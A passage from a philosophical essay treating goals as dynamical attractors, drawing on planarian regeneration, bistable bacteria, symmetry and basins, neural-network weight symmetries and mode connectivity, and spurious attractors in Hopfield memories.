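An untreated worm cut in the same way always regrows one head, so the treatment had also affected the normal-looking worms. Durant and colleagues call these worms cryptic. Their anatomy, the activity of the head and tail genes tested, and the distribution of dividing stem cells were all normal, but a voltage-sensitive dye showed a difference. In a normal worm, cells near the surface have a smaller voltage across their membranes at the head than at the tail. The cryptic worms that went on to grow two heads also had a region of head-like voltage at the tail.

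SCH-28080 is a drug that raises the voltage across the membranes, so the last two rows show a test of whether voltage helps cause the change or merely accompanies it. A third of the two-headed worms went back to one head and stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting without the drug. This is good evidence that the electrical state is part of the cause, but weaker evidence that it is the whole cause, since the drug failed to restore the other two thirds.

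The three kinds of worm differ in stability. Under repeated cutting in water, normal and two-headed worms keep their form, but about a quarter of the cryptic ones become two-headed each time. If that proportion held and one followed a single piece of each worm, about 6% of the cryptic lines would still have one head after ten cuts. So the cryptic form lasts as long as nobody cuts the worm, but repeated cutting gradually moves cryptic lines into the two-headed attractor.

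### A rewritten target or another attractor?

The biologist Michael Levin, whose laboratory did this work, holds that the treatment rewrote a stored target. *Bioelectric networks* claims that an electrical circuit in the tissue sets the number of heads, that an experimenter can reset it from its built-in value of 1 to 2, and that the worm then regrows whatever the circuit specifies. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin 2022) classes simple self-regulating systems as ones that an engineer can control by changing a set point, as on a thermostat, without knowing how the system will reach it.

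On the other reading, the rules of the tissue always allowed two stable body plans, and the octanol moved some pieces from one basin into the other without rewriting anything. Levin's laboratory also describes the result this way. The 2017 paper refers both to rewriting the worm's normal pattern and to a "multistable" switch, and Durant's dissertation, *The Biophysical Regulation of Target Morphology in the Planarian Flatworm*, combines the ideas in the phrase "multistable anatomical targets".

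Untreated tissue sometimes grows two heads, as it should if the two-headed plan was there all along. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* cites a report of four two-headed worms in a single untreated culture of another planarian species. *A comparative analysis of planarian regeneration specificity reveals tissue polarity contributions* (Cleland, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36% of one-millimetre pieces cut from large *Girardia sinensis* grew two heads without any drug, while pieces twice as long mostly grew normally. Flattening a tail-to-head chemical gradient before the cut made two heads more common.

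Species differ, however. Cleland and colleagues saw no two-headed worms among about 400 pieces of *Schmidtea mediterranea*. The octanol experiments used *D. japonica*, and Durant and colleagues say that pieces of the size they used never grow two heads spontaneously. The short pieces therefore show that unaltered planarian tissue can build the two-headed form, but they don't show that the form would persist through later cuts.

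One difficulty with the thermostat comparison is that heating comes on as soon as the dial is turned up, whereas a cryptic worm stays one-headed for weeks and changes only if someone cuts it. This could be because the target affects regeneration only after an injury, and Durant and colleagues do at one point define target morphology as the form to make upon future injury. But the cryptic worm does not reliably make any one form. Two neighbouring pieces of the same treated animal can turn out differently, which looks more like chance than a target of two heads. The explanation Durant and colleagues propose fits this variation better than their claim that the target has been rewritten. In their model, a signal from the head normally suppresses head growth at the rear wound. In cryptic worms the signal has broken down and the two outcomes compete, which would mean that the worms have lost a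 memory without gaining a new one.

Two-headed worms are a better case for a stored target, because they regrow two heads every time, but the store might be just the body itself. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, 2019) proposes that nerve fibres carry the molecules that determine whether each wound grows a head or a tail, and that the overall direction of the fibres sets the head-to-tail axis. In a two-headed worm the nerves run both ways, so the middle piece starts regrowing with nerves already laid out for two heads. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* reports something similar in a different, microscopic flatworm. Of five middle pieces that had kept only a rear-facing head, three retained it, and when they later divided, the new heads faced the same way. The nerves less easily explain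 the cryptic worms, whose nervous systems looked normal.

The philosopher Wiktor Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, regards all talk of stored information in these experiments as a provisional sketch. This sketch maps voltages onto informational states before anyone has worked out the full mapping, partly because biologists already think of nerve signals this way. He considers this a legitimate way to start a research programme, with predictable risks. One is that a researcher who looks for a function in one structure will overlook the other parts that contribute to it.

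Much of the disagreement disappears if we count the dial's position as part of the thermostat's state. The dial stays wherever someone leaves it, so turning it moves the device from one resting state to another without changing how it works. Likewise, if the voltage pattern is one of the worm's variables, rewriting it moves the worm into another basin. The drug that restored the one-headed form fits this account, because it brought back the old state and that state lasted. It is still disputed whether the pattern represents a body that the cells compare with the one they have or is simply one of the causes of what grows next, and the cutting experiments do not settle this.

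### Same rules, same inputs, different goals

The bacteria and the worms give a new argument about goals:

1. What a system's goal is depends only on what the system and its surroundings are like now.
2. Its goal is the end state that it now reliably moves towards and returns to.
3. Two bacteria with the same genes, in the same medium, can move towards and return to different end states.

The two bacteria therefore have different goals, although they follow the same rules and receive the same inputs. They differ only in their present state, so that state must help determine the goal, as the conditional-goals reading holds.

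Someone who finds this unacceptable can reject the second premise and say that a goal belongs to the rules. Both bacteria then have the same goal, which has to cover both end states. On this disjunctive reading, reaching either state counts as success.

Someone who thinks natural selection gives organisms their goals would naturally reject the first premise. The two bacteria have different pasts but inherited the same goal from the same ancestors. Producing proteins for a sugar that isn't there wastes resources, so the induced cell in a TMG medium would be failing at that goal. This argument works for TMG, but it doesn't show that selection always favours one state. *Is Transcriptional Regulation of Metabolic Pathways an Optimal Strategy for Fitness?* points out that hysteresis can be the best policy if every switch slows growth for a while, and that a population whose cells differ may survive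 a disaster that would kill a uniform one. In such a population, selection would favour having some cells in each state, and neither state would be a mistake.

The third premise is compatible with the idea that goals depend only on the present. A past that leaves no trace has no effect. If x is at 0.5 and h is zero, x goes to +1 however it got to 0.5. History seems to matter by itself only when an observer has left out a variable. For example, a normal worm and a cryptic worm have the same anatomy, but a voltage dye shows that their electrical states differ. Someone who looked only at anatomy might conclude that the worms' histories alone give them different futures.

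The conditional-goals reading is more convincing for some systems than for others. In the equation, x is both the system's position and the only thing that determines where it is heading, so saying that crossing zero gave it a new goal adds nothing to saying that it crossed zero. By contrast, when an experimenter cuts off both heads of the two-headed worm, its anatomy is far from the end state, but something in the remaining piece still leads it back to two heads. That something persists while the anatomy changes and steers the change, which is roughly what one expects of a goal. The reading also allows for failure here, because a damaged piece could keep the pattern for two heads and die before growing them. The bacteria are closer to the equation, since the permease that keeps an induced cell induced is one of the products that define the induced state.

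### Staying with a goal when a better one appears

People have goals if anything does, and they often keep pursuing one after a better one has become available. In *Goals as dynamical attractors*, Aenugu proposes that pursuing a goal creates an attractor in the process that selects a person's actions. In the proposed circuit, activity for each goal reinforces itself and inhibits activity for the others. A slower signal, which Aenugu calls momentum, builds up with progress and changes how strongly the circuit holds the current goal. On this account, switching goals is hard because it requires working against the dynamics that sustain the current one.

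This would produce hysteresis. Someone already pursuing goal A would stay with it until goal B was more attractive by some margin, and someone pursuing B would not switch to A until A was more attractive by some margin. When neither goal was ahead by enough to cause a switch, two people with the same tastes and options would pursue different goals if they had started with different ones.

Aenugu's evidence comes from simulations and from artificial neural networks, some of which learned to imitate people choosing among goals over an extended task. Caltech's *What Makes Us Persist Toward Long-Term Goals?* describes an earlier game that Aenugu designed with John O'Doherty, in which players collected cards in three suits (cat, hat and car) and had to decide when to give up on one suit for another. Attractor-like activity in a network that imitates such players shows that attractors could produce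 the behaviour, but not that they do so in a brain.

Some persistence also has a simpler explanation. A player who needs one more cat card and three more hat cards has a good reason to stay with cats even if hats have become slightly more common. That player might be comparing the two suits afresh on every turn, with no attractor involved. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could raise and lower the appeal of hats while keeping the number of cards still needed the same for both suits. If players still switched at one level of appeal as it rose and at another as it fell, the number of cards needed could not be the reason.

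Even then, the persistence need not be a mistake. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that behaviour usually attributed to the sunk-cost fallacy may save mental effort, protect a decision from interference and keep people going when rewards are far off. They suggest that the brain may use separate procedures for choosing a goal and pursuing it. If so, people are more like the two-headed worm than the equation, in that one part of their state holds the goal and another records their progress. A player who moves from cats to hats has changed that goal but has usually kept the goal of doing well at the game.

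## End states related by symmetry

A player who completes the cat suit and one who completes the hat suit have done equally well if the game rewards both equally, so we might count the two outcomes as one goal. For some systems, this idea can be made exact because a symmetry of the dynamics relates the end states.

### What a symmetry does to attractors and basins

A symmetry of the dynamics is a transformation that commutes with the rule of motion. Transforming a state and then letting it evolve gives the same result as letting it evolve and then transforming it. If g is the transformation and Φₜ(x) is the state that x reaches after time t, then

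Φₜ(gx) = gΦₜ(x)

In the equation dx/dt = h + x − x³, swapping x and −x is a symmetry when h is zero. The swap reverses the sign of x − x³, so two trajectories that start as mirror images remain mirror images.

Xie (2025), in *Symmetry Transfer to Basins and Enhancement at Basin Boundaries*, proves what such a transformation does to basins, provided that it preserves distances. Suppose that x settles into an attractor A, so the distance from Φₜ(x) to A shrinks to zero. Transforming both leaves the distance between them unchanged, so gΦₜ(x) approaches gA. But gΦₜ(x) is also the path that starts at gx. Every start that leads to A therefore has a counterpart that leads to gA, which is an attractor too, and

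B(gA) = gB(A)

The two basins have equal size if the density of starts is also symmetric. With h at zero and uniform starts between −2 and 2, each attractor has a basin stability of 0.5. With uniform starts between −1 and 2, two thirds of the starts lead to the upper attractor, although the rule of motion is the same.

A symmetry carries each attractor either onto itself or onto another attractor that shares no state with it. Schenker and Swift's *Observing the Symmetry of Attractors* gives the example of a ruler balanced on its end, which falls either left or right. Reflection swaps the two outcomes. In the ring of 83 clocks, reversing the order of the clocks leaves the aligned state unchanged but turns a state with one twist into a state with one twist the other way.

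When h is 0.2, swapping x and −x is no longer a symmetry. A map that stretches the line unevenly still exchanges the two attractors and commutes with the motion, but it fails the condition about distances. Such a map can be built by choosing one starting point on each side of the basin boundary and pairing the positions that the two trajectories occupy at each earlier and later time. The states beyond the attractors need a second pairing of the same kind. If such maps counted as symmetries, the two attractors of this equation would be symmetric for every h that allows two, so calling them symmetric would not distinguish one such h from another.

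### Counting related states as one

Mathematicians form a quotient of a system by treating states that a symmetry relates as a single state. In the equation with h at zero, this means ignoring the sign of x, which one can do by following y = x² instead:

dy/dt = 2x(x − x³) = 2y(1 − y)

Since y is never negative, it stays at 0 if it starts there and otherwise goes to 1. The bistable system therefore has a single attractor when described by y.

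The quotient also changes what counts as recovery. If a disturbance moves x from 1 to −0.3, x never returns to 1. The same disturbance moves y from 1 to 0.09, and y then climbs back to 1.

The disjunctive reading is strongest when the end states are related by symmetry. Flint's definition lets whoever applies it choose how to group end states, but here the rule of motion determines the grouping. The symmetry also provides an argument against the single-goal reading. If a system's goal depends only on its rule of motion, a transformation that leaves the rule unchanged must also leave the goal unchanged. The swap turns "reach +1" into "reach −1", so neither can be the goal by itself. The swap does leave "reach +1 or −1" unchanged.

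The argument is sound if goals depend only on the rule, but two other readings are also consistent with it. The swap does not change the energy, x⁴/4 − x²/2, so the goal could be to lower that. The swap also does not change the instruction "go to +1 from positive states and to −1 from negative ones", which is the conditional-goals reading.

Grouping end states related by symmetry can change which one has the largest basin. In the ring of clocks, treating the two directions of twist as one reduces the 41 attractors to 21, and the single-twist state then has a larger basin than the aligned state. The symmetry does not justify grouping states with different numbers of twists.

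Attractors can also share a basin boundary without being related by symmetry. Newton's method, a standard procedure for solving equations, has three attractors when applied to z³ = 1 in the complex plane, one at each root. Rotating the plane by a third of a turn carries each basin to the next, and every point on the boundary of one basin is on the boundary of all three. Xie shows that the basins still share their whole boundary for an equation whose roots form a triangle with three unequal sides, so no distance-preserving symmetry relates the attractors.

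### The road, the magnet and the molecule

Driving on the left and driving on the right would be equivalent end states, and could be counted as one, for a country with no neighbours and no imported cars. Each driver is safest on the side that everyone else uses, so either convention maintains itself, and most people care only that everyone follows the same one. But the symmetry also requires mirroring steering wheels, junctions and neighbouring countries. When Sweden changed from left to right in 1967, its neighbours already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. Samoa changed from right to left in 2009 so that people could import cheaper used cars from Australia and New Zealand.

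A small magnet is equally stable pointing up or down if there is no outside magnetic field. For someone who uses it to pick up nails, either direction will do. A computer memory can use the same magnet to store a bit, with up as 1 and down as 0. The physics of the magnet is still symmetric, but reversing the magnet that holds the first digit of 00000011 changes the stored number from 3 to 131. (The same symmetry gives some pattern-storing networks an unwanted reversed copy of every pattern.)

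A designer could make part of the symmetry harmless again by using two magnets for each bit. The bit is 1 if the magnets point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions, so reversing both leaves it unchanged, while reversing only one changes it. The pair's four states then form two classes, although the physics of two separate magnets would allow all four to count as one. The user's purpose determines which states to treat as equivalent.

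Many molecules have two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. In surroundings without handedness, the two forms have the same energy and react at the same rates. The body is built largely from molecules of one handedness, so replacing only a drug or scent with its mirror image is not a symmetry of the whole system. For example, one form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects around 1960, also has two forms, and animal experiments link the harm mainly to one of them. Giving patients only the other form would not have made the drug safe, because each form turns into the other in the body within hours.

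A symmetry in how a system moves does not imply that whoever values the outcome is indifferent between the end states it relates, nor does indifference imply symmetry. The square-root program treats positive and negative guesses alike, but a carpenter who needs the diagonal of a square has no use for a negative length. The toy homeostat is a case of indifference without symmetry. Any of four settings meets its either-or goal, but x returns to zero at a different speed under each, so no symmetry relates them.

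One could include the carpenter in the system. If the carpenter changes every negative answer to a positive one, this preference makes the dynamics of the combined system asymmetric. A claim that two end states are equivalent should therefore specify whether the system includes its users.

### What a small bias does

Few real systems are exactly symmetric. Setting h to 0.05 moves the equation's attractors only slightly, to −0.97 and 1.02, and the boundary to −0.05. How much this asymmetry matters depends on how the system reaches its end state.

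| How the system reaches its end state | At the upper attractor, h = 0 | At the upper attractor, h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| From a start drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 | 50% | 51% |
| After a very long run with noise (diffusion constant 0.05) | 50% | 87% |
| By slow change from one attractor to two | 50% | 100% |

The last row uses the equation with an adjustable coefficient, dx/dt = h + ax − x³, and raises a slowly from −1 to 1. With h at zero, x rests at 0 until a becomes positive. That state then becomes unstable, and the slightest disturbance determines whether x goes up or down. With h at 0.05, x starts a little above zero and rises smoothly. The lower attractor does not appear until a reaches about 0.26, and by then x is near 0.58, well inside the upper basin. A small magnet that cools slowly in a weak field tends to end up aligned with the field for the same reason.

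Strictly speaking, any bias breaks the symmetry, so the quotient no longer applies. Ignoring a bias of 0.05 would cause almost no error for random starts, but for the slow change it would leave out the only factor that determines the outcome.

### Relabelling the units of a network

Neural networks have enormous numbers of end states related by symmetry. Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower its loss, a measure of error. A simple network has a hidden layer of units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results, applies a function such as tanh, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights.

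Two kinds of change leave the output exactly as it was. One is to swap two units together with all their weights. The other is to reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, which works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, 3 tanh(2x) and −3 tanh(−2x) are the same function. A layer of n units has n! possible orders and 2ⁿ choices of sign, so

number of equivalent settings = n! × 2ⁿ

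A network with three hidden units has 6 × 8 = 48 equivalent settings, and one with ten has about 3.7 billion. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network with one hidden layer of tanh units has no other equivalent settings unless some units are redundant (recounted in Sweeney 2026, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*).

Reordering the units is a symmetry of training as well as of the output. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) that the usual random starting weights do not favour any order, and that reordering the units before training gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. The same holds for the signs when positive and negative starting weights are equally likely. All 48 settings then have basins of equal size.

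Two settings of a network's weights can give the same output without being equally likely end states of training. For example, ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But this rescaling changes the distances between settings, and rescaling before ordinary training generally gives a different result from rescaling after it. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, point out that training favours settings with balanced weights, whereas every order of the units is equally likely.

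Designers sometimes add a bias by holding some weights at fixed random values, so that the units are no longer interchangeable. Bürgin and colleagues found that the effect depends on the data as well as the design. Two units may both be able to compute the same feature, but one may need larger weights to do it. Since training tends to favour small weights, the other unit tends to learn the feature in every run. If the data vary in only a few directions, the difference in required weight size can be so small that the units remain interchangeable in practice.

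Equivalent settings also differ for anyone who needs to refer to particular units or coordinates. Sweeney changed the order and signs of the internal coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model, without changing its output. Sweeney then transferred to it an adapter, a small set of weight changes that had taught the original model to judge whether film reviews were positive. The adapter gave 94.4% accuracy when Sweeney applied the same reordering and sign changes to it, but 52.3%, no better than having no adapter, when Sweeney applied only the reordering.

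### The single-basin conjecture

Two networks trained from different random starts are not exact relabellings of each other. Entezari and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that most solutions found by standard training would lie in a single low-loss region if someone reordered their units suitably. (Researchers in this field call such a region a basin, but it is not a basin of attraction, since training usually starts outside it.)

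The test is to move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and track the loss. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss rises above a straight line between its values at the two ends. Two networks can have a high barrier between them even if they compute the same function. For example, 3 tanh(2x) and −3 tanh(−2x) are equal, but halfway between their weights every weight is zero, so the unit outputs zero for every input. Entezari and colleagues supported the conjecture with experiments on more than 3,000 trained networks, but proved it only for untrained networks with one hidden layer.

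A year later, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) found suitable orders within minutes by pairing units with similar weights. The barrier fell to zero between very wide versions of ResNet, an image-recognition network, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. On the larger ImageNet dataset, it fell by 67%. A barrier remained for narrow networks and early in training. The paper also constructed solutions that no reordering connects without a barrier. Standard training does not produce these solutions, so they do not refute the conjecture, but they show that the conjecture is about training rather than network design.

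Rescaling provides another counterexample. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that rescaling can make the barrier between two solutions arbitrarily high. Suppose two weights should multiply to 1. The settings (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are both correct, but halfway between them the product is 50.5 × 0.505, or about 25.5.

Pairwise tests also don't show that three networks share one region. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that one order of a network's units may connect it to a second network while a different order connects it to a third. For all three to share one region, a single order would have to work for both connections. Early evidence suggested that this becomes easier as networks get wider.

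Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have further equivalent settings, because one can rotate some of their internal coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) searched for the reorderings and rotations that gave the lowest loss between two networks.

| Loss barrier between two networks | Image transformers (CIFAR-10) | Small GPT-2-style language models |
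|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Reordering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transformed both networks instead of only one. They brought the barrier close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters, and found only small barriers for models with billions. But rotations need not be symmetries of training, even though the rotated settings compute the same function. Theus and colleagues trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so does not commute with rotation. Training may therefore not reach the rotated settings equally often.

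Two networks can have a low barrier between them even without alignment. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that widening the networks was enough to bring the barrier close to zero, provided that they corrected how confident the averaged network's predictions were. Shuffling the units at random before averaging did little harm. In a wide enough network, the two sets of computations barely interfere, so averaging preserves both and the result acts like a vote between the original networks. A low barrier is therefore weak evidence that two networks are the same solution with the units in a different order.

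In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) combined two ResNets, each trained on a different five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They reordered the units to reduce interference, then added the two sets of weights. The merged network was 83% accurate on images from both groups of classes, compared with 80% when the two original networks' outputs were averaged. The originals were not relabellings of one solution, since neither had seen the other's classes. Even networks with equally low loss on the same task can behave differently on new inputs, whereas the 48 settings of a three-unit layer give the same output for every input.

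## Unintended attractors in associative memories

Relabelling a network's units produces extra end states that are as good as the original, but other extra end states are a nuisance. A network designed or trained to settle into certain states usually also settles into others that nobody intended, which are called spurious attractors. This definition refers to intentions, so it leaves open whether anything about the network itself distinguishes spurious attractors from intended ones.

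The best-understood cases are associative memories, which recover a whole item from part of it. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. An ideal memory would produce the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and even from the misspelling "Vannier". Hopfield proposed a network that recovers patterns of pluses and minuses in this way.

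### Storing and recalling a pattern

The network has N units, and the state sᵢ of each unit is +1 or −1. (Hopfield used 0 and 1, but noted that a version with ±1 stores twice as much.) Suppose an engineer wants to store p patterns, and ξᵢ is the value of unit i in one of them. The strength of the link between units i and j is

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × the sum of ξᵢξⱼ over all p patterns, with wᵢᵢ = 0

Each pattern therefore adds 1/N to the link between two units if their signs in the pattern match, and subtracts 1/N if they differ. This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

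To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version and updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. The unit adds up the signals from all the others and takes the sign of the total:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, then sᵢ becomes the sign of hᵢ

The overlap m between the current state and a pattern measures how well they match. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they agree in half the units and −1 if they differ in every unit. In a large network, the signal hᵢ is almost exactly the sum of mξᵢ over all the patterns. If 10% of a stored pattern's units are wrong, the overlap is 0.8, so each unit receives 0.8 times its correct value plus interference from the other patterns. When the interference is small, every wrong unit flips back the next time it updates.

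Hopfield also defined an energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, over all pairs with i ≠ j

If unit i flips, E changes by −hᵢ times the change in sᵢ. The rule only flips a unit to the sign of hᵢ, so each flip changes E by −2|hᵢ|. The energy never rises, and since the network has a finite number of states, it must stop at a local minimum. The calculation requires the link from i to j to be as strong as the link from j to i.

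### Reversed patterns and mixtures

Flipping every unit leaves the energy unchanged, so the reverse of each stored pattern is also an attractor. An engineer can handle this by reserving one unit that is + in every stored pattern and reversing the result whenever that unit ends at −.

Mixtures are harder to avoid. A unit can have any of eight combinations of signs across three patterns A, B and C. If the patterns are random, each combination occurs in about an eighth of the units. The last row below gives each unit the sign it has in most of the three patterns.

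| Group of units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| C | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Majority | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |

The majority state agrees with each of A, B and C in six of the eight groups, or 3/4 of the units, so each overlap is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The signal to each unit is therefore half the sum of its signs in the three patterns. This is ±1.5 in groups 1 and 8 and ±0.5 in the rest, always with the sign the unit already has. No unit flips, so the network stays in a state that nobody stored. Reversing one or more of the three patterns before taking the majority gives other mixtures in the same way. Two patterns don't mix like this, because their signs cancel wherever they disagree.

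The energy per unit is p/(2N) minus half the sum of the squared overlaps. With random patterns, the small accidental overlaps with the other patterns roughly cancel the first term. That leaves −½ for a stored pattern and −½ × 3 × ¼ = −0.375 for a three-pattern mixture. Larger mixtures have higher energies.

| Number of patterns mixed | Overlap with each | Energy per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a memory) | 1 | −0.500 |
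| 3 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| 5 | 0.375 | −0.352 |
| Very many | near 0 | −0.318 |

Mixtures greatly outnumber memories. A network of 1,000 units that stores 20 random patterns has 20 memories, their 20 reversals and about 9,000 three-pattern mixtures.

How often the network ends in a mixture depends on where it starts. Suppose a large network stores only three random patterns. It ends in a memory or its reverse if the starting state's overlap with one pattern is larger in size than its other two overlaps combined, and otherwise it ends in a mixture. About 65% of completely random starts lead to memories or reversals and 35% to mixtures, so the mixtures' basin stability is about 0.35 for random starts. But someone using the memory would start from a damaged pattern. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (2026) points out that even a badly corrupted memory keeps a substantial overlap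 with the original, while its overlaps with the other patterns are close to zero, and concludes that the probability of falling into a mixture then vanishes as the network grows. The mixtures' basin stability is therefore practically zero for these starts.

Hopfield ran networks of 30 units with five stored patterns from random starting states. About 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its reverse, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states of "no obvious meaning". Some of the ten intended end states were 20 times as likely as others, although the storage rule treated all the patterns alike.

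### Too many patterns

Interference grows with the load, p/N. When the network is in a stored pattern, the interference at each unit has a standard deviation of about √(p/N), and the correct signal is 1. In a three-pattern mixture, most units receive a signal of only 0.5, so they tolerate half as much interference and therefore about a quarter of the load. *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) gives the full calculation, and the ratio is similar, with these mixtures stable below a load of about 0.03 and stored patterns below 0.138.

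Retrieval fails abruptly when the network stores more than 0.138 patterns per unit. At that limit, the interference from other patterns has a standard deviation of 0.37, which alone would make about 0.4% of a memory's units wrong. Those errors weaken the correct signal and add to the interference, which causes more errors. Just below the limit, this process stops with about 1.5% of the units wrong. Above it, the errors keep spreading until no stored pattern can be retrieved.

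An overloaded network still settles, but into spin-glass states, which have no substantial overlap with any stored pattern. Physicists named these states after magnetic materials whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions and freeze in disordered arrangements. The states exist at every load, and Amit and colleagues derived their energy per unit as −1/π − √(2α/π), where α is the load.

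| Load | Energy of a memory | Energy of a spin-glass state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.50 | −0.43 |
| 0.051 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| 0.138 | −0.50 | −0.61 |

Between 0.051 and 0.138, then, the network recalls its patterns almost perfectly even though meaningless states have lower energy. (The calculation uses an approximation that fails at very low noise, and Amit and colleagues expected a more exact one to raise both limits slightly.)

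### Is low energy the network's goal?

On the energy reading, the network's one goal is to lower E, and its attractors achieve this to different degrees. This reading accounts well for spurious states, because a mixture has an energy of −0.375 and so meets the goal less well than a memory, which has an energy of −0.5. Unlike the disjunctive reading, it allows a system to settle and still do badly.

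Treating the lowest-energy state as the goal suits networks that engineers build to solve problems. If each link represents a constraint, such as "these two units should agree", then a state with lower energy violates fewer constraints or less important ones. A local minimum with high energy is therefore a poor solution.

For a memory, however, ranking end states by energy gives the wrong order. In a network of 1,000 units with 100 stored patterns, every correct recall would rank as a worse result than a spin-glass state. A perfect minimizer would also be useless as a memory. Watson, Buckley and Mills (2009), in *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, note that if Hopfield networks were effective optimizers, every stimulus would appear to be the same pattern. Recall depends on stopping at the nearest minimum, even when there are deeper ones elsewhere.

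The energy reading also needs a reason to single out E. Whenever a deterministic system settles, some quantity decreases throughout, even if it is only the time left until the system reaches its end state. If any decreasing quantity could be the goal, the energy reading would be as trivial as saying that the goal is to end in some attractor. The square-root program at least contains the function that it reduces, but no part of a Hopfield network calculates E, since each unit responds only to its own incoming signals.

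Finally, some networks settle without having this energy function. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random links whose strength differed by direction, so the proof that energy never rises did not apply. In 50 runs with one set of these links, the network always reached one of the same two or three end states. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) also limits the energy landscape to networks with symmetric links. The network behaves similarly with and without symmetric links, so it would be odd if it had a goal only when they were symmetric.

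### A network that learns from its own end states

A harder test of the energy reading comes from a network that changes its own links. In *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems* (Watson, Buckley and Mills, 2011), the links initially represent a problem with many local minima. The procedure, which the 2009 report describes in more detail, has four steps:

1. Start the network in a random state and let it settle.
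2. Strengthen the link between every two units that ended with the same sign, and weaken the link between every two that ended with opposite signs, by a very small amount.
3. Restart from a new random state and repeat thousands of times.
4. Judge each end state by its energy under the original links, which the experimenters keep as a separate copy.

One network had 100 units in 20 groups of five, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. All the links favoured agreement, so the two best states were all plus and all minus. But once the units in a group agreed, the weak links from other groups could not flip them one at a time. The network therefore had about a million local minima, one for each way of assigning a sign to every group.

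Over a middle range of strengths for the weak links, the learning network found a best state about 100 times sooner, on average, than the same network without learning. In that time, the network without learning would have had only about a 1% chance of visiting a best state even once. The best state's basin must therefore have grown before the learning network first reached it, so the network could not simply have been repeating a lucky result.

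This was possible because every local minimum contains some information about the best state. The weak links between two groups make them end with the same sign slightly more than half the time. Over many runs, the small changes add up and strengthen those links, so more groups agree in later runs, which strengthens the links further. Watson, Mills and Buckley add in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* that low-energy states tend to have large basins in such networks, so the network visits them more often and reinforces them more.

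The result favours the energy reading over the disjunctive one. If the goal were only to be in some attractor, the network would have succeeded on its first run, and the later improvement would have nothing to do with its goal. The energy reading accounts for the improvement, at least when learning is slow. When the experimenters set the learning rate too high on a different problem, the network permanently settled on one state from every start, and that state was not the best. The learning rule did not correct this, because it strengthens whatever state the network has just reached.

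It also matters which energy one measures, because changing the links changes the energy that the network lowers during a run. Learning a state lowers its energy under the new links whether the state is good or bad, so only the original energy separates good outcomes from bad ones. When learning changes the links directly, the only clean record of the original energy is the experimenters' copy. Under the right conditions, the network reliably reaches states with lower original energy, but it does not adjust its learning rate to preserve those conditions, so its behavior falls short of having low energy as a goal.

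*Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* reports the same effect in a network where nobody designed the learning. Each agent changes its behaviour, and more slowly its relationships, to increase its own benefit. If occasional disturbances knock the network out of its current state, the total benefit also rises. Watson and colleagues state that this requires no motivation in the system as a whole.

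### What makes an attractor an error?

A three-pattern mixture passes the tests of plasticity and persistence because the network reaches it from many starting states and returns to it after a few units are flipped. At low load, the mixture has a smaller basin and higher energy than a memory, but these are differences of degree, and at higher loads spin-glass states have lower energy than memories.

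This leads to an argument that errors depend on something outside the dynamics. Someone who presents a damaged copy of A and gets a mixture of A, B and C has received a wrong answer, but nothing in how the network settles makes it wrong. It must be wrong because of the engineer's design, the training history or, for a memory in an animal's brain, natural selection. The alternative is to say the network's goal is "memory or mixture", which turns the error into a success, as in Fodor's disjunction problem.

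The obvious objection is that history does not change what the system does now. Hopfield's storage rule provides an exact example. Take 80 units in eight groups of ten, and consider two sets of four patterns:

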